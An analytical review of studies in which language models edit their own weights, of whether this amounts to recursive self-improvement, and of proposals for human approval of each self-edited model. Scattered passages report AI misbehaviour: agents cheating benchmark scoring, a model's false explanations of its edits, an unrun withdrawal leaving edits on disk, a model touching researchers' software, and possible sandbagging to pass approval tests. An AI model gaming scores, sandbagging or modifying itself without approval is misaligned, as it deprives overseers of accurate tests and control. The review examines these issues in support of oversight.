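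They also tried a frozen editor, which keeps its original weights while the solver changes, as in the Illinois sessions. On average, it did about as well as self-editing and random search, so letting the editor change along with the solver brought no clear benefit.

A third control also removed the search. For each test, Ling and colleagues drew 352 random edits and applied each one alone to the original model. They called an edit helpful or harmful only if its result fell above or below the middle 90% of the normal variation between repeated runs of the unedited model. If none of the 352 edits had any effect, about 18 would land above this range by chance. On GSM8K, 24 landed above it and 78 below. Helpful random edits are therefore rare, but they do exist. The researchers rescored the top eight on 512 more questions, and the best of these, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, reached 22.3%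 on the full test.

The MIT researchers published two of Astra's edits to the same model. The simpler one sets 256 columns of an attention output matrix to zero. It does no better than the best of 352 random edits, scoring within a third of a point of it on both tests. This doesn't mean that a typical random edit is as good as Astra's, but it does mean that the simpler edit is no evidence of insight into the weights. The stronger edit beats everything else in the table. It uses a direction calculated from the model's hidden states, which the random program had no way to produce.

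Syed's training experiments on the same model help explain why random changes sometimes work. Training 1,398 weights at random positions left the MATH-500 score at 16.3%, about where it started, while training the same number at well-chosen positions raised it to 42.9%. But training 139,750 weights at random positions raised it to 43.4%, so the positions hardly matter when that many weights change. A random edit usually still lacks the right values, which Syed found through gradient descent.

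The self-edits that scored above 60% have no proper control, because Ling and colleagues ran the random search only against the shuffled interface and those scores came from the ordered one. A random program that favoured the first entries on the list, as the editor did, might find the same change to layer 0 within a few tries, but no one has run that test.

### Opposite changes to how fast memory fades

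In both studies, some of the best edits changed how fast memory fades in linear-attention layers. The 27B model's best edit raised the time-step biases, which makes memory fade faster. Most of the successful edits to the 0.8B model lowered the log decay rates in layer 0, which makes memory there fade more slowly.

The changes also differ in size. The speed of fading is proportional to exp(A), where A is the log decay rate, so subtracting 3.2 from A divides the speed by e^3.2, or about 25. In the made-up head used earlier, the 27B model's edit lowers the share of an old memory that survives after 1,000 tokens from 29% to 13%. Subtracting 3.2 from A would instead raise it from 29% to 95%.

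One of the top MATH-500 models, which scored 24.2%, includes this same subtraction. It differs from the original in only 16 numbers, the log decay rates of layer 0. A later edit in the same run multiplied the first three of them by −5.179. If a rate stood at −4 by then, it became about 21, and a head with that rate loses its whole memory at every token. The combined edits therefore probably make thirteen heads retain information for much longer, while the other three retain none. The last two changes to the model that scored 32.2% included raising one head's log decay rate to 8.7, which also wipes that head's memory at each token.

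Slower forgetting helped the smaller model, and so did a mixture of slower and faster forgetting. This counts against a simple reading of the 27B model's explanation, that faster forgetting keeps its reasoning from getting stuck. The models and layers differ, so both explanations could still be correct for their own case. Alternatively, disturbing these layers in almost any way might break a pattern of repetition. A quick test would be to lower the 27B model's time-step biases by 0.5 instead of raising them.

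### What the 0.8B result does to the scale claim

The 0.8B model shows that a model doesn't need 27 billion weights to write an edit that improves it. The claim that the ability emerges with scale is therefore too strong if taken literally, though the models had very different tasks in the two studies.

| | 27B model, eight checked sessions | 0.8B model in *Self-WSP* |
|---|---|---|
| How the editor works | Long reasoning, then Python code | Short replies on a fixed form |
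| What it can inspect | All weights, hidden states, graded answers | Statistics and up to 64 values per tensor |
| Who designs the tests | The model | The program |
| Who keeps or drops an edit | The model | The program |
| Average gain without picking the best runs | 1.4 points | 24.7 points on GSM8K, 7.7 on MATH-500 |

The small model had far more to gain than the 27B model, because it left about 90% of its answers unfinished, compared with a third for the 27B. The last row therefore doesn't show that the small model is the better editor.

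*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that gains depend on which model is edited. GPT-6 Astra edited both Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and on all seven benchmarks the best gain during the search was larger for the 0.8B model. One edit to the 9B model gained 29.7 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500, where the unedited model already scored 97.7%.

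A lack of room to improve can't explain the Illinois failures, though, because the 9B and 2B models both had more room than the 27B model did. The Illinois problems were harder and the token limit was lower, so the 9B model failed about half of the problems and the 2B model ran out of tokens on 87% of them.

Hu and colleagues also ran one search three times with the same editor, model and task, and the gains on MATH-500 were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. Even with an editor as strong as Astra, a single session could have been very misleading, and the smaller Illinois models had only one session each.

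There is better evidence that editing skill grows with general ability. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave several models the same 42 tasks with other networks' weights, so only the editor varied. It strictly limited test runs, because an editor with unlimited runs could find an edit by trial and error. Overall scores rose with size across three Claude 5.5 models, from 0.402 (Haiku) to 0.466 (Sonnet) and 0.535 (Opus). The gap was widest for writing a network from scratch, where scores rose from 0.369 to 0.829. Scores for repairing faulty networks rose less, from 0.300 to 0.404. None of the three did better than guessing at telling an impossible edit from a difficult one.

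This supports a weaker version of the Illinois claim, that stronger models are better at working with weights, with no sharp point where the ability appears. The evidence is indirect because none of these models edited itself and they differ in more than size.

A direct test would have to separate three things that change together in the Illinois study: the editor, the weights it edits and the quality of its experiments. Researchers could separate the first two by having each model edit the others' weights. If the 27B model improved the 9B model's weights and the 9B model ruined the 27B model's, the difference would lie in the editor. Researchers could isolate the third by testing every model's proposed edits in one fixed loop like Ling and colleagues', with random edits as a control. If the 27B model's edits did no better than the 2B model's or the random ones, its advantage would lie in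 running and judging experiments, as Fan and colleagues suspect. If they did much better, it would mean that size also improves the edits themselves.

A quicker first step is to give the 9B model more sessions under the rules that worked for the 27B model. It would take eleven straight failures to make a success rate of one in four unlikely, because a model with that rate would fail eleven times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹). At three hours per session, eleven sessions would take about 33 hours.

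## Whether this is recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each improved system is also better at improving itself, so each round helps the next. Neither study of self-editing has shown this. In the Illinois study, no edited model made further edits. In the study of the 0.8B model, edited models made further edits but were no better at it than the original.

### From Good's argument to three conditions

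The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea in the mid-1960s. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument doesn't explain how a machine would improve itself. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design, the Gödel machine, which is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It searches for mathematical proofs about itself and makes a change only when it has proved that

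expected utility after the rewrite > expected utility of keeping the current code and searching on

Utility here is whatever score the machine's designers chose. Both sides of the comparison cover everything the machine would do later, including further rewrites, so a change that helps now but blocks better changes later would not qualify.

The proof requirement makes the design very hard to build. Nobody knows how to prove, for example, that adding 0.5 to every time-step bias in a 27-billion-weight model will help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes how later systems moved towards the idea by replacing proof with testing, and the Illinois researchers also rely on tests. But a test can be wrong, as when the edit from session 1 passed the check on reserved problems and then made no clear difference on the held-out ones.

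Neural networks that change their own weights are also an old idea. Ling and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Schmidhuber and point out that such networks were trained specifically to do this. The Illinois claim to be first is narrower because it concerns a general-purpose language model that chooses the changes by reasoning.

Three conditions separate recursive self-improvement from a single successful edit:

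1. The edited model becomes the next editor.
2. It is a better editor than the model before it.
3. The gains don't run out after a few rounds.

A loop can meet the first condition without the second, in which case it is an ordinary search that replaces its editor each time.

### The case for a path

Fan and colleagues don't claim to have built the full loop of recursive self-improvement. They call self-rewriting a necessary step and their sessions a first step, and they give three reasons to expect more.

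The researchers mainly argue that training and inference (running a finished model) need not be separate stages. A model can rewrite itself with only what it needs to run, so it could work, collect its failures and edit itself between tasks. The researchers suggest that a robot could do this between attempts at a job, much as sleep consolidates what a person learned during the day.

They also expect stronger models to be better at it, because only their largest model succeeded. They suggest setting an improved model to work on itself again. Finally, they note that each session behind the two large gains took a few hours on a single GPU, so people without a training cluster could try it.

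The cost argument is sound if someone else has already paid to train the model, but it has a practical limit. A session needs some way to check success, and these experiments relied on reference answers, which don't exist for much of the work people want from a model. The argument from scale is plausible, but it rests on one session per task for each of the smaller models.

The word "necessary" is harder to defend, because an AI system could meet all three conditions by designing better training runs for its successors, without editing a weight directly. Self-rewriting is one route, and its advantage is that it takes little compute.

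### How readers received the paper

The most favourable comment came from Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, who said the paper "could be cited in the future as a major turning point". Downes also thought the abstract alone was probably enough to get the gist, but its words "only rises" could mislead readers into thinking that each session built on the last.

Some coverage made this mistake, including Faisal (2026), *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, which said that the gains "compounded". Faisal also attributed the 6.6-point gain to weakening a direction in the model's hidden states, but that gain came from raising the time-step biases. The first version of the abstract could lead readers to the second error, because it describes only one kind of edit to the undamaged model, direction removal.

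*递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a long review on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, is more cautious. It ranks systems on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 2, an agent changes its own tools, memory and workflow. At level 3, a model takes part in changing its own weights or training, and at level 4 the full loop runs, with measurable feedback from each round to the next. The review counts self-rewriting as experimental evidence for level 3. But it credits the model with eight consecutive rounds of improvement, when the model submitted an edit in only three of the eight sessions.

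There was little direct criticism in the first weeks. By about 21 November, the paper's Hugging Face page had two comments, one from the first author and one from a program that lists similar papers. *Self-WSP* comes closest to an objection when it says that Fan and colleagues improved the 27B model "using a frozen copy as editor". The description is neutral, but the use of a frozen editor is the main reason their experiment isn't recursive.

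### Whether an edited model is a better editor

Fan and colleagues list a session run by the self-edited model as future work. Until someone runs that session, nobody can say whether the 6.6-point edit makes the 27B model a better editor, and either result is plausible.

The editor reasons before each action, in replies of up to 12,000 tokens, so it might waste fewer turns if the edit makes long reasoning finish more often. But the edit also makes 48 of the model's 64 layers forget faster, and a session's conversation can reach 90,000 tokens before the software restarts it from the model's notes. An edited model that loses track of its earlier test results could be a worse editor, even though it scores higher on short maths problems.

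A fair test would give the original and the edited model the same weights to edit, because otherwise one might have more room for improvement to work with than the other. Two of the eight checked sessions produced a clear gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from that rate to one in two, researchers would need about 55 sessions with each model. At three hours per session, those 110 sessions would take 330 hours, or about two weeks on one GPU, plus the time for the final evaluations.

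In the 0.8B study, each edited model did make the next edit, but there was little reason to expect the edits to make the model a better editor. The successful edits mostly stopped it from looping in thinking mode, and it proposed its edits with thinking switched off.

### Why the gains would run out

The evidence so far suggests that edits like these only help the 27B model finish its answers. If so, they could raise its score to at most about 86%, because about 86% of its finished answers are right. The model started at 57.2%, so these edits could add at most about 29 points, and the best one has already added 6.6.

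Further rounds would probably gain less each time, whereas in an intelligence explosion each round would gain more than the last. Session 8's edit cut the share of unfinished answers by 22%, from 33.6% to 26.1%. If every later edit also removed 22% of the unfinished answers that remained, the next three would add about 5.0, 3.9 and 3.0 points to the score. Five successful edits in a row would bring the score to about 78%.

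The estimate is probably too high. The answers that still run out of tokens may belong to the hardest problems, and fewer than 86% of those might be right. Successive edits may also overlap. The edits from sessions 2 and 8 change different weights, so researchers could apply both to one copy of the model and check whether the gains add up. Fan and colleagues don't report this test, which would need no new session.

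The 0.8B results show a similar pattern. Across all the models Ling and colleagues evaluated, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as the share of unfinished answers rose. In their long runs, most of the gain came soon after the switch to the ordered list, and typical runs made little progress afterwards, which is also what would be expected if there were a ceiling.

The ceiling applies to edits that help a model finish, but other edits could in principle add ability. In the MIT experiments, GPT-6 Astra wrote a small Go-playing network from scratch. Nobody has shown a language model adding a new skill to its own weights in this way, though. A self-improvement loop would need such edits to continue past the first 29 points.

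### Models that write their own training data

SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, comes closer to meeting the second condition because it trains the editing skill directly. In its main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of implications. Brief fine-tuning on the notes changes the model's weights. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward for writing those notes. Over two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model learns to write notes that raise its score more after fine-tuning.

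| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

The last two rows use the same passages and fine-tuning method, and the model gained 7.3 points between them by getting better at writing its own updates, which the Illinois study leaves out. However, people designed the reward and the reinforcement learning. The updates also interfere with each other, and when the researchers applied many in a row, the model gradually forgot the earlier passages.

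Later work gave the model more control by letting it write its own instructions for producing the notes. With an archive of past instructions to learn from, it wrote instructions that worked almost as well as the best one written by people. Without the archive, its instructions only matched a weaker one.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a coding agent changes its own code but not the weights of its language model. The agent consists of the language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, the parent changes its own code, and the system tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that still work go into the archive, including some that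 score worse than their parents, because a later change may build on them.

On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best agent rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The full system also clearly outperformed a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same. The 0.8B model showed no benefit when tested against this kind of control. The difference makes sense because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at modifying itself, whereas answering school maths questions has little to do with editing weights.

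The system never changes the weights of the language model inside the agent, which limits how much the agent can gain from better tools. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive are also fixed, and the researchers leave changing them to future work.

Later systems address some of these limits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how productive their whole lines of descendants are. This is closer to what the second condition requires, because an agent can score well and still produce poor successors. Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

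ELITE, from November 2026, tries to reduce the cost of testing. Several copies of an agent each make different changes, and the system reads their code and merges the compatible ones, without using task scores to choose between them. Huxiu's November review gives these results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the test:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | Time for the search, relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
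| Starting agent | 60.0% | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | about 8.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | about 3.2 |

AIDE² is the most relevant successor because the agent it improves does machine-learning research. It ran for eight days without human help and found seven successive improvements to the agent's search strategy, memory and handling of long texts. Each accepted version became the next researcher. On four benchmarks that the search hadn't used, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had built by hand. On another set of tasks, the share of runs in which it cheated the scoring fell from 55% to 32%.

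AIDE² therefore meets the first condition, and its gains carry over to new tasks. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an earlier Huxiu review, argues that AIDE² fails the second because nobody has shown that its later versions are better at designing the next improvement. The review says the same of the whole field, which is slightly too strong given the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine study, but it is right that no public system has shown improvement that speeds itself up.

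Repeated self-improvement can also make agents good only at the tasks they keep adapting to, a problem that eight separate sessions could avoid. A method called RRSI, which the November review also covers, limits the size of each change and uses a critic to reject changes that look specific to the test. A chain of Illinois sessions would need similar protection, or new reserved problems for each session, because edits that passed the same check by luck would accumulate.

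### AI that helps to build the next AI

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from the companies that train the largest models. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its model Claude does. IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

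Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks, which it sampled from July's internal records and sorted into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude may be biased in rating its own contribution, but the rise since February is too large for a modest bias to explain.

The share of the work that Claude leads differs from the resulting gain in research speed. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none. If nothing else changed, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks would raise that figure, while supervision and waiting for computing power would lower it.

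Other companies' figures should also be read carefully. Huxiu's November review reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code changes involve very little human interaction. On OpenAI's "RSI Index", which covers tasks such as debugging research systems and improving training methods, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. As Huxiu's September review points out, OpenAI has not published the full set of questions or the formula for the score, so 57.9% doesn't mean that recursive self-improvement is more than half complete.

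In these laboratories, Claude writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, and people use this work to train a new model by gradient descent on large clusters. The new model then takes over the research tasks. This differs from self-rewriting because Claude doesn't change the weights it is running on. The loop takes months and needs people at several points, but training can add abilities the old model lacked, so the ceiling near 86% doesn't apply to it.

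It also comes closer to meeting the three conditions. Each new model becomes the next research assistant, and the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests that newer models are better at the job, although staff may also have learned to delegate more. Whether the gains continue depends on computing power and on how much of the remaining work AI can take over. If recursive self-improvement arrives in the next few years, it will more likely come from this kind of loop than from a model adjusting its own biases. Self-rewriting could still become one of an AI researcher's tools, especially for quick repairs that don't justify another training run.

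## The request that a person approve every self-made model

In their closing sentence, Fan and colleagues ask that each new version of a model that has rewritten itself be tested for safety as well as performance on the task, and "confirmed by a person before it is used". They don't specify who should confirm it, which tests should come first or what counts as use.

In the authors' own sessions, the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the earliest sessions, whatever edit was on disk at the end counted as submitted, so the model could withdraw an edit only by deleting it. The experiments didn't break the authors' rule, because nobody used the edited models outside tests. But the paper reports no safety evaluation of any of them, so the authors recommend a procedure they haven't tried.

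The word "used" needs a definition. Test runs can't count as use, because an edited model has to run before anyone can evaluate it. The 0.8B model in *Self-WSP* is a harder case, because every edit that passed the program's test immediately became part of the next editor. A strict reading would have required a person to confirm roughly 430 edits, while a looser one would have required confirming only the final models. The looser reading seems enough for a small model that can only fill in a form, but not for an editor that can run code or reach the internet, since it could do harm during the search.

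The request also leaves out models that other models edit. GPT-6 Astra's changes to the small Qwen model would not need approval, although they could have the same side effects for users as a self-edit.

### Approving session 8's edit

Suppose a company runs Qwen3.5-27B as a general assistant, and a reviewer must decide whether to install the edit from session 8. The edit adds 0.5 to the time-step biases of 48 layers. It fits on one line, and anyone who knows the architecture can read it.

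The reviewer should first check that the stored weights match that line. In its first session, the 27B model decided to withdraw its edit and put the code for deleting it in its last message. The software didn't run that code, so ten edited matrices stayed on disk. The researchers counted the edit as withdrawn, but a company that relied on the model's message could have installed weights the model had rejected. A short script that compares every tensor with the published weights would catch the mismatch.

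Undoing the edit is also easy. Fan and colleagues compare it to taking back a commit, a recorded change in a programmer's version history. The company should keep the original 48 vectors, because subtracting 0.5 would not always restore them exactly. The 16-bit format rounds some of the sums.

The reviewer can't tell from the code how the model will behave, and even the maths results need a closer look. The unedited model got about 2,240 of its 3,920 held-out answers right, and the edited model got 182 of those (about 8%) wrong. Some of them would have changed in any rerun, so the reviewer should rerun the unedited model to see how many. The share of answers that finish with a wrong result also rose slightly, from 9.2% to 10.1%. For some users this matters more than the gain, because a wrong answer may be harder to notice than an unfinished one.

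Small changes to a model's weights can alter its safety behaviour, even if nobody intended them to. The reviewer would therefore need at least the following tests, with the edited and unedited models side by side:

| Test | Reason | Existing result for the unedited model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall from long texts | Faster fading could lose early facts | 66.1 on AA-LCR, 60.6 on LongBench v2 |
| Questions about images | Images pass through the same layers | 84.3% on six benchmarks |
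| Coding, translation, conversation | The edit affects every task | Would need a new run with the same settings |
| Dangerous requests | The model may refuse less often | None in the paper |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The model may refuse too often | None in the paper |
| Rules stated early in a long conversation | The model may stop following them | None in the paper |
| Tasks with tools | The model may exceed its permissions | None in the paper |

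The test of early rules matters especially for session 8's edit, because the edit makes most layers lose early text sooner and companies usually state an assistant's rules at the start of a conversation.

The safety tests also have to be large. An edited model that complies with 1% of dangerous requests would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300 in a test. A perfect score on 300 requests therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests. An assistant that receives a thousand dangerous requests a day could pass the 300-request test and still comply with up to ten of them daily.

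Software can run most of this review, but a person has to choose the tests, read the surprising answers and decide how much loss elsewhere is acceptable in exchange for better maths. On the published evidence, a reviewer could reasonably approve session 8's edit for competition maths where someone checks the answers, but approving it for a general assistant would be premature.

### The Beijing statement is stricter

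In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems should not do or be able to do. The first is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and ...". This also covers building a different system that is about as capable or more so.

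Under the Illinois request, a model could improve itself and a person would approve the result afterwards. The Beijing statement requires people to approve and take part in the improvement. It also limits what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses the result.

The Illinois sessions probably stay within this red line, because people started each one, supplied the tools and set the limits. A program that started sessions by itself and installed the results would cross it. The robot that Fan and colleagues imagine, which rewrites itself between attempts at a job, would also cross it unless a person took part each time. Their own request would also require a person's approval before each new attempt, and they don't explain how this fits with a robot that keeps learning as it works.

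The statement puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross a red line, and suggests thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Only testing is currently realistic for an edit like session 8's. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a meeting in Venice later in 2024, adds that developers of the most advanced systems must show their national authorities that those systems will not cross a red line.

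Neither statement is law. According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the proposal, but their enthusiasm did not make it an enforceable rule.

### European duties depend on training compute

The EU's AI Act gives companies duties, such as documentation, if they are the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens, and the law firm Slaughter and May summarises the test in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One sign of such a change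 is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Session 8 involved no training, so its training compute is zero. The answer would be the same if all its computation counted. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. For a model with N weights and D training tokens, a session that processes t tokens exceeds the one-third mark if

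2Nt > ⅓ × 6ND, which simplifies to t > D

The session would have to process more text than the model was trained on. Session 8 can't have processed more than 100 million tokens under the limits that Fan and colleagues set. Models like this one are trained on trillions of tokens, at least 10,000 times as many.

The broader question is whether the change was significant. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge says the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. A gain of 6.6 points on maths problems would hardly qualify, but an edit that made a model much more dangerous might, however little compute it took. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. Under that wording, a self-edit would almost never count.

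This gap exists because the Commission wanted to spare people who make small changes, and it says that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold too. But the rule uses compute as a rough measure of how much a model has changed, and self-rewriting makes that measure less reliable. The guidelines include a section on their own review, so the Commission could add a test based on measured changes in behaviour. Even then, the duties would mainly concern documentation, and nobody would have to approve an edit before use.

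### Company frameworks set thresholds for whole models

The largest AI companies have written their own rules for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks "AI self-improvement", which it defines as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It has two thresholds:

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls.
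- **Critical:** the model can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an agent that is better than human research scientists. Another would be a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, kept up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A 27B model that clearly improved its maths in two of eight sessions is far below both thresholds, and the framework covers only OpenAI's own models. The thresholds apply to what a model can do for research as a whole, while the Illinois request applies to each new version, however weak.

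In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was changing these rules. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model at the Critical level in any category.

Two newer documents come closer to requiring approval of each version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Like the EU guidelines, this requirement applies when a model is trained, so it would miss a model that rewrites its own weights without training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes one review before a model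 moves from research to staff use and another before release. A model that edited itself after release would already have passed both reviews, so they would cover its edits only if OpenAI treated each one as a new model.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set their thresholds by how much research a model can do. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One threshold in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that such policies also share a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are in place. A small self-edit by a weak model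 would not reach any of these thresholds.

It also matters who measures. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in continuing. The person who confirms a self-edit would have the same conflict of interest if they worked for the team that wants the better score.

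### What approval achieves

The best argument for having a person approve each edit is that someone is then responsible for it. In ordinary fine-tuning, a person chooses the training data and decides to use the result. In session 8, no person chose which numbers to change or by how much, and the model decided to submit. If the edited model later caused harm, its user, its original developer and whoever started the session could each blame the others. Requiring confirmation would identify who approved the edit. The organisation should be responsible for the quality of the tests, since a reviewer can't fairly be blamed for effects the tests didn't cover.

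Requiring approval is also a small burden at the current pace. The eight checked sessions took up to three hours each and produced three submitted edits, so one GPU running around the clock would give a reviewer about three decisions a day. Rejecting an edit does little harm, because the old weights still work. A bad edit that gets approved is easy to remove, but removing it doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime.

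The model must also be unable to install an edit without approval. In one of the early, unsealed Illinois sessions, the 2B model loaded part of the researchers' software and created an empty folder beside it. This was harmless, but a company would need to firmly separate the place where a model writes edits from the weights that serve its users.

### Where a signature falls short

Anyone can download Qwen3.5-27B and run a session at home, and no approver would know. Fan and colleagues present this openness as an advantage, but their request for approval then depends on these users choosing to follow it. A company or hosting site can still require approval for the models it offers. It could publish a hash of each approved version, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, so that users can check what they are running. The hash wouldn't stop someone who wants an unapproved model.

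**There would be too many edits to review carefully.** With a thousand GPUs instead of one, the three decisions a day become 3,000. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers. They would mostly see harmless changes to lists of numbers and would soon approve edits out of habit. Closer checks take much longer. The Illinois researchers went through all 573 code runs from nine sessions, about 64 per session, to make sure that no model had opened forbidden files.

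The usual reply is to let automatic tests reject most edits first. This would help only if the tests are large and separate from those used in the search. Even with the larger test batches in *Self-WSP*, accuracy on separate questions from the harder maths test's training set fell in a third of the rounds in which the program kept an edit.

Even a careful reviewer can't detect a change that appears only in situations nobody tested. The model's own account is unreliable too, as the false explanations in the 0.8B study showed. A capable model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and says that evaluators should work around it or assume the worst plausible result. There is no evidence that the 27B model did this, but any model able to do it could undermine approval based on tests.

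Small losses can also add up. Each edit might make a model one percentage point worse at refusing dangerous requests, a difference too small for a test of ordinary size to detect. After ten edits, refusals could be ten points lower, even though every version passed when compared with the one before. Reviewers should also compare each new version with the original model and set a limit on the total loss.

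These problems are good reasons to scale approval to risk instead of asking for the same signature every time. For example:

| Where the edited model runs | What happens before use |
|---|---|
| A sealed test environment | Software records the edit, and nobody has to approve it |
| One person's own work | Automatic tests, then the user's decision |
| An assistant with many users | Safety tests by a separate team, then a named reviewer |
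| A leading company's strongest model | Outside evaluation, then a decision by senior management |

A company could also approve a type of edit in advance, such as shifts of up to 0.5 in the time-step bias that pass a fixed set of tests. A robot could then adjust itself overnight without waiting for a person. This would relax the request considerably, since a person would approve the procedure rather than each model. It would be safe only if the tests covered the situations the robot meets.
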